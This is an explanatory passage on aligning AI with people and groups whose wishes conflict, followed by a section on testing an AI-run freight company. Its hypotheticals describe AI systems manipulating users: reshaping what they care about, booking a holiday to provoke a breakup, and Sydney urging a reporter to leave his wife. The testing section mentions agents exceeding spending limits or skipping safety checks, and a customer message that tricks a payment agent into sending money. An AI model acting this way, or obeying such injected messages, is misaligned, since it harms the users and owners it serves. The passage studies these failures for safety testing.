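If the strongest desire always wins, this person will work late. If an AI adds up the scores, it will favour going home, by 11 to 10. If it doubles the career scores first, which may be an equally good way to measure them, it will favour working late, by 20 to 12. Choosing the option that is better for every part doesn't settle the matter, because each option is worse for at least one part.

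*The self-unalignment problem* describes three possible targets for an AI and a difficulty with each:

- The AI could aim at whatever the person's own procedure produces. Someone asks an assistant to help them get more done at work. The assistant notices that friends, family and art take up their attention, and makes them care less about these things.
- The AI could aim at what the parts want, and combine their wishes in a better way than the person does. Someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. After simulating years of inner dialogue, the AI concludes that they would really prefer to break up, and it books somewhere horrible to start a fight.
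- The AI could learn a model of the whole person and then give every part more capacity to think. Some values may be harder to compute or represent than others, so the result could depend more on how the AI scales them up than on what the person originally wanted.

Several familiar solutions also have problems. Asking people how they would like to settle their conflicts can create new conflicts over the method. Critch's theorem shifts influence towards the members that predict best, and Kulveit and Hadshar consider it somewhat cruel that a member could lose its say because it forecasts badly. Markets may favour values that take little computation. Kulveit and Hadshar are more sympathetic to coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the idea of doing what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but they think it is far too imprecise to build.

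The best defense of the fifth inference is that we might be able to treat a person as a single agent for most purposes, even if they have parts. A theory of when several agents count as one might show when this is safe. It already seems safe for narrow requests. Someone who asks for the cheapest ticket to Leeds that arrives before noon may have mixed feelings about the trip, but an AI can buy the ticket without resolving them. Treating the person as a single agent becomes less safe as requests become more open-ended, and it is least safe when the AI has the power to change what the person wants.

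Another suggestion is that an AI should do what people say and avoid causing damage. In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected that people also disagree about what counts as damage. For example, they disagree about whether cosmetic surgery harms or improves the body, and it is unclear whether copying someone's mind into a computer would kill them.

Groups can also have conflicting wishes. Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Although this looks like plain misalignment, Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter probably also wanted a shocking story, which he got. Part of Microsoft may have wanted attention, and another part may have feared bad publicity. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that unless developers specify how an AI should handle conflicting wishes, almost any behaviour will fit some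 definition of alignment. They don't conclude that Sydney was well aligned.

### Testing an automated firm

Some researchers imagine a firm run entirely by AI agents, and argue that it could be aligned and misaligned at the same time, depending on what kind of agent we take it to be. Suppose it is a freight company. An economist would see a well-behaved business that obeys the law and earns money for its shareholders. A decision theorist would see an agent that carries out its stated objective perfectly. Someone who studies cooperation would see one of several rivals racing to cut maintenance costs, which makes all of their lorries less safe. A biologist would compare it to a field planted with a single crop, because every lorry depends on the same software and one fault could stop them all.

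These descriptions can all be true at once. The company can serve its shareholders while endangering other drivers, just as an employee can be loyal to a firm but bad for its customers. Alignment is a relation, so a claim that the company is aligned needs to specify what it is aligned with and in what respect. The choice of description affects which failures people look for.

| Question | What to test |
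|---|---|
| Can the payment agent exceed its spending limit? | That agent alone, with inputs designed to make it fail |
| Can one customer trick the company into revealing another's address? | The agents that handle messages and records, connected as they will be in use |
| Will the company skip safety checks although nobody told it to? | The whole company, in simulated conditions that are new to it |
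| Will competition drive it to cut maintenance? | Several companies together in a simulated market |
| Is its stated objective what its owners and the public want? | The objective itself, by asking them and looking for disagreements |

Tests on single agents usually require the fewest resources, and when one fails, the developers know what to repair. Tests on the whole company can reveal problems that other tests miss, but finding the cause takes further experiments, such as removing one agent or blocking one channel at a time. Developers also need to repeat the tests on connected agents whenever the connections change. If the company lets its payment agent read customer messages, every agent is the same as before, but a customer may now be able to write a message that causes the company to send money.
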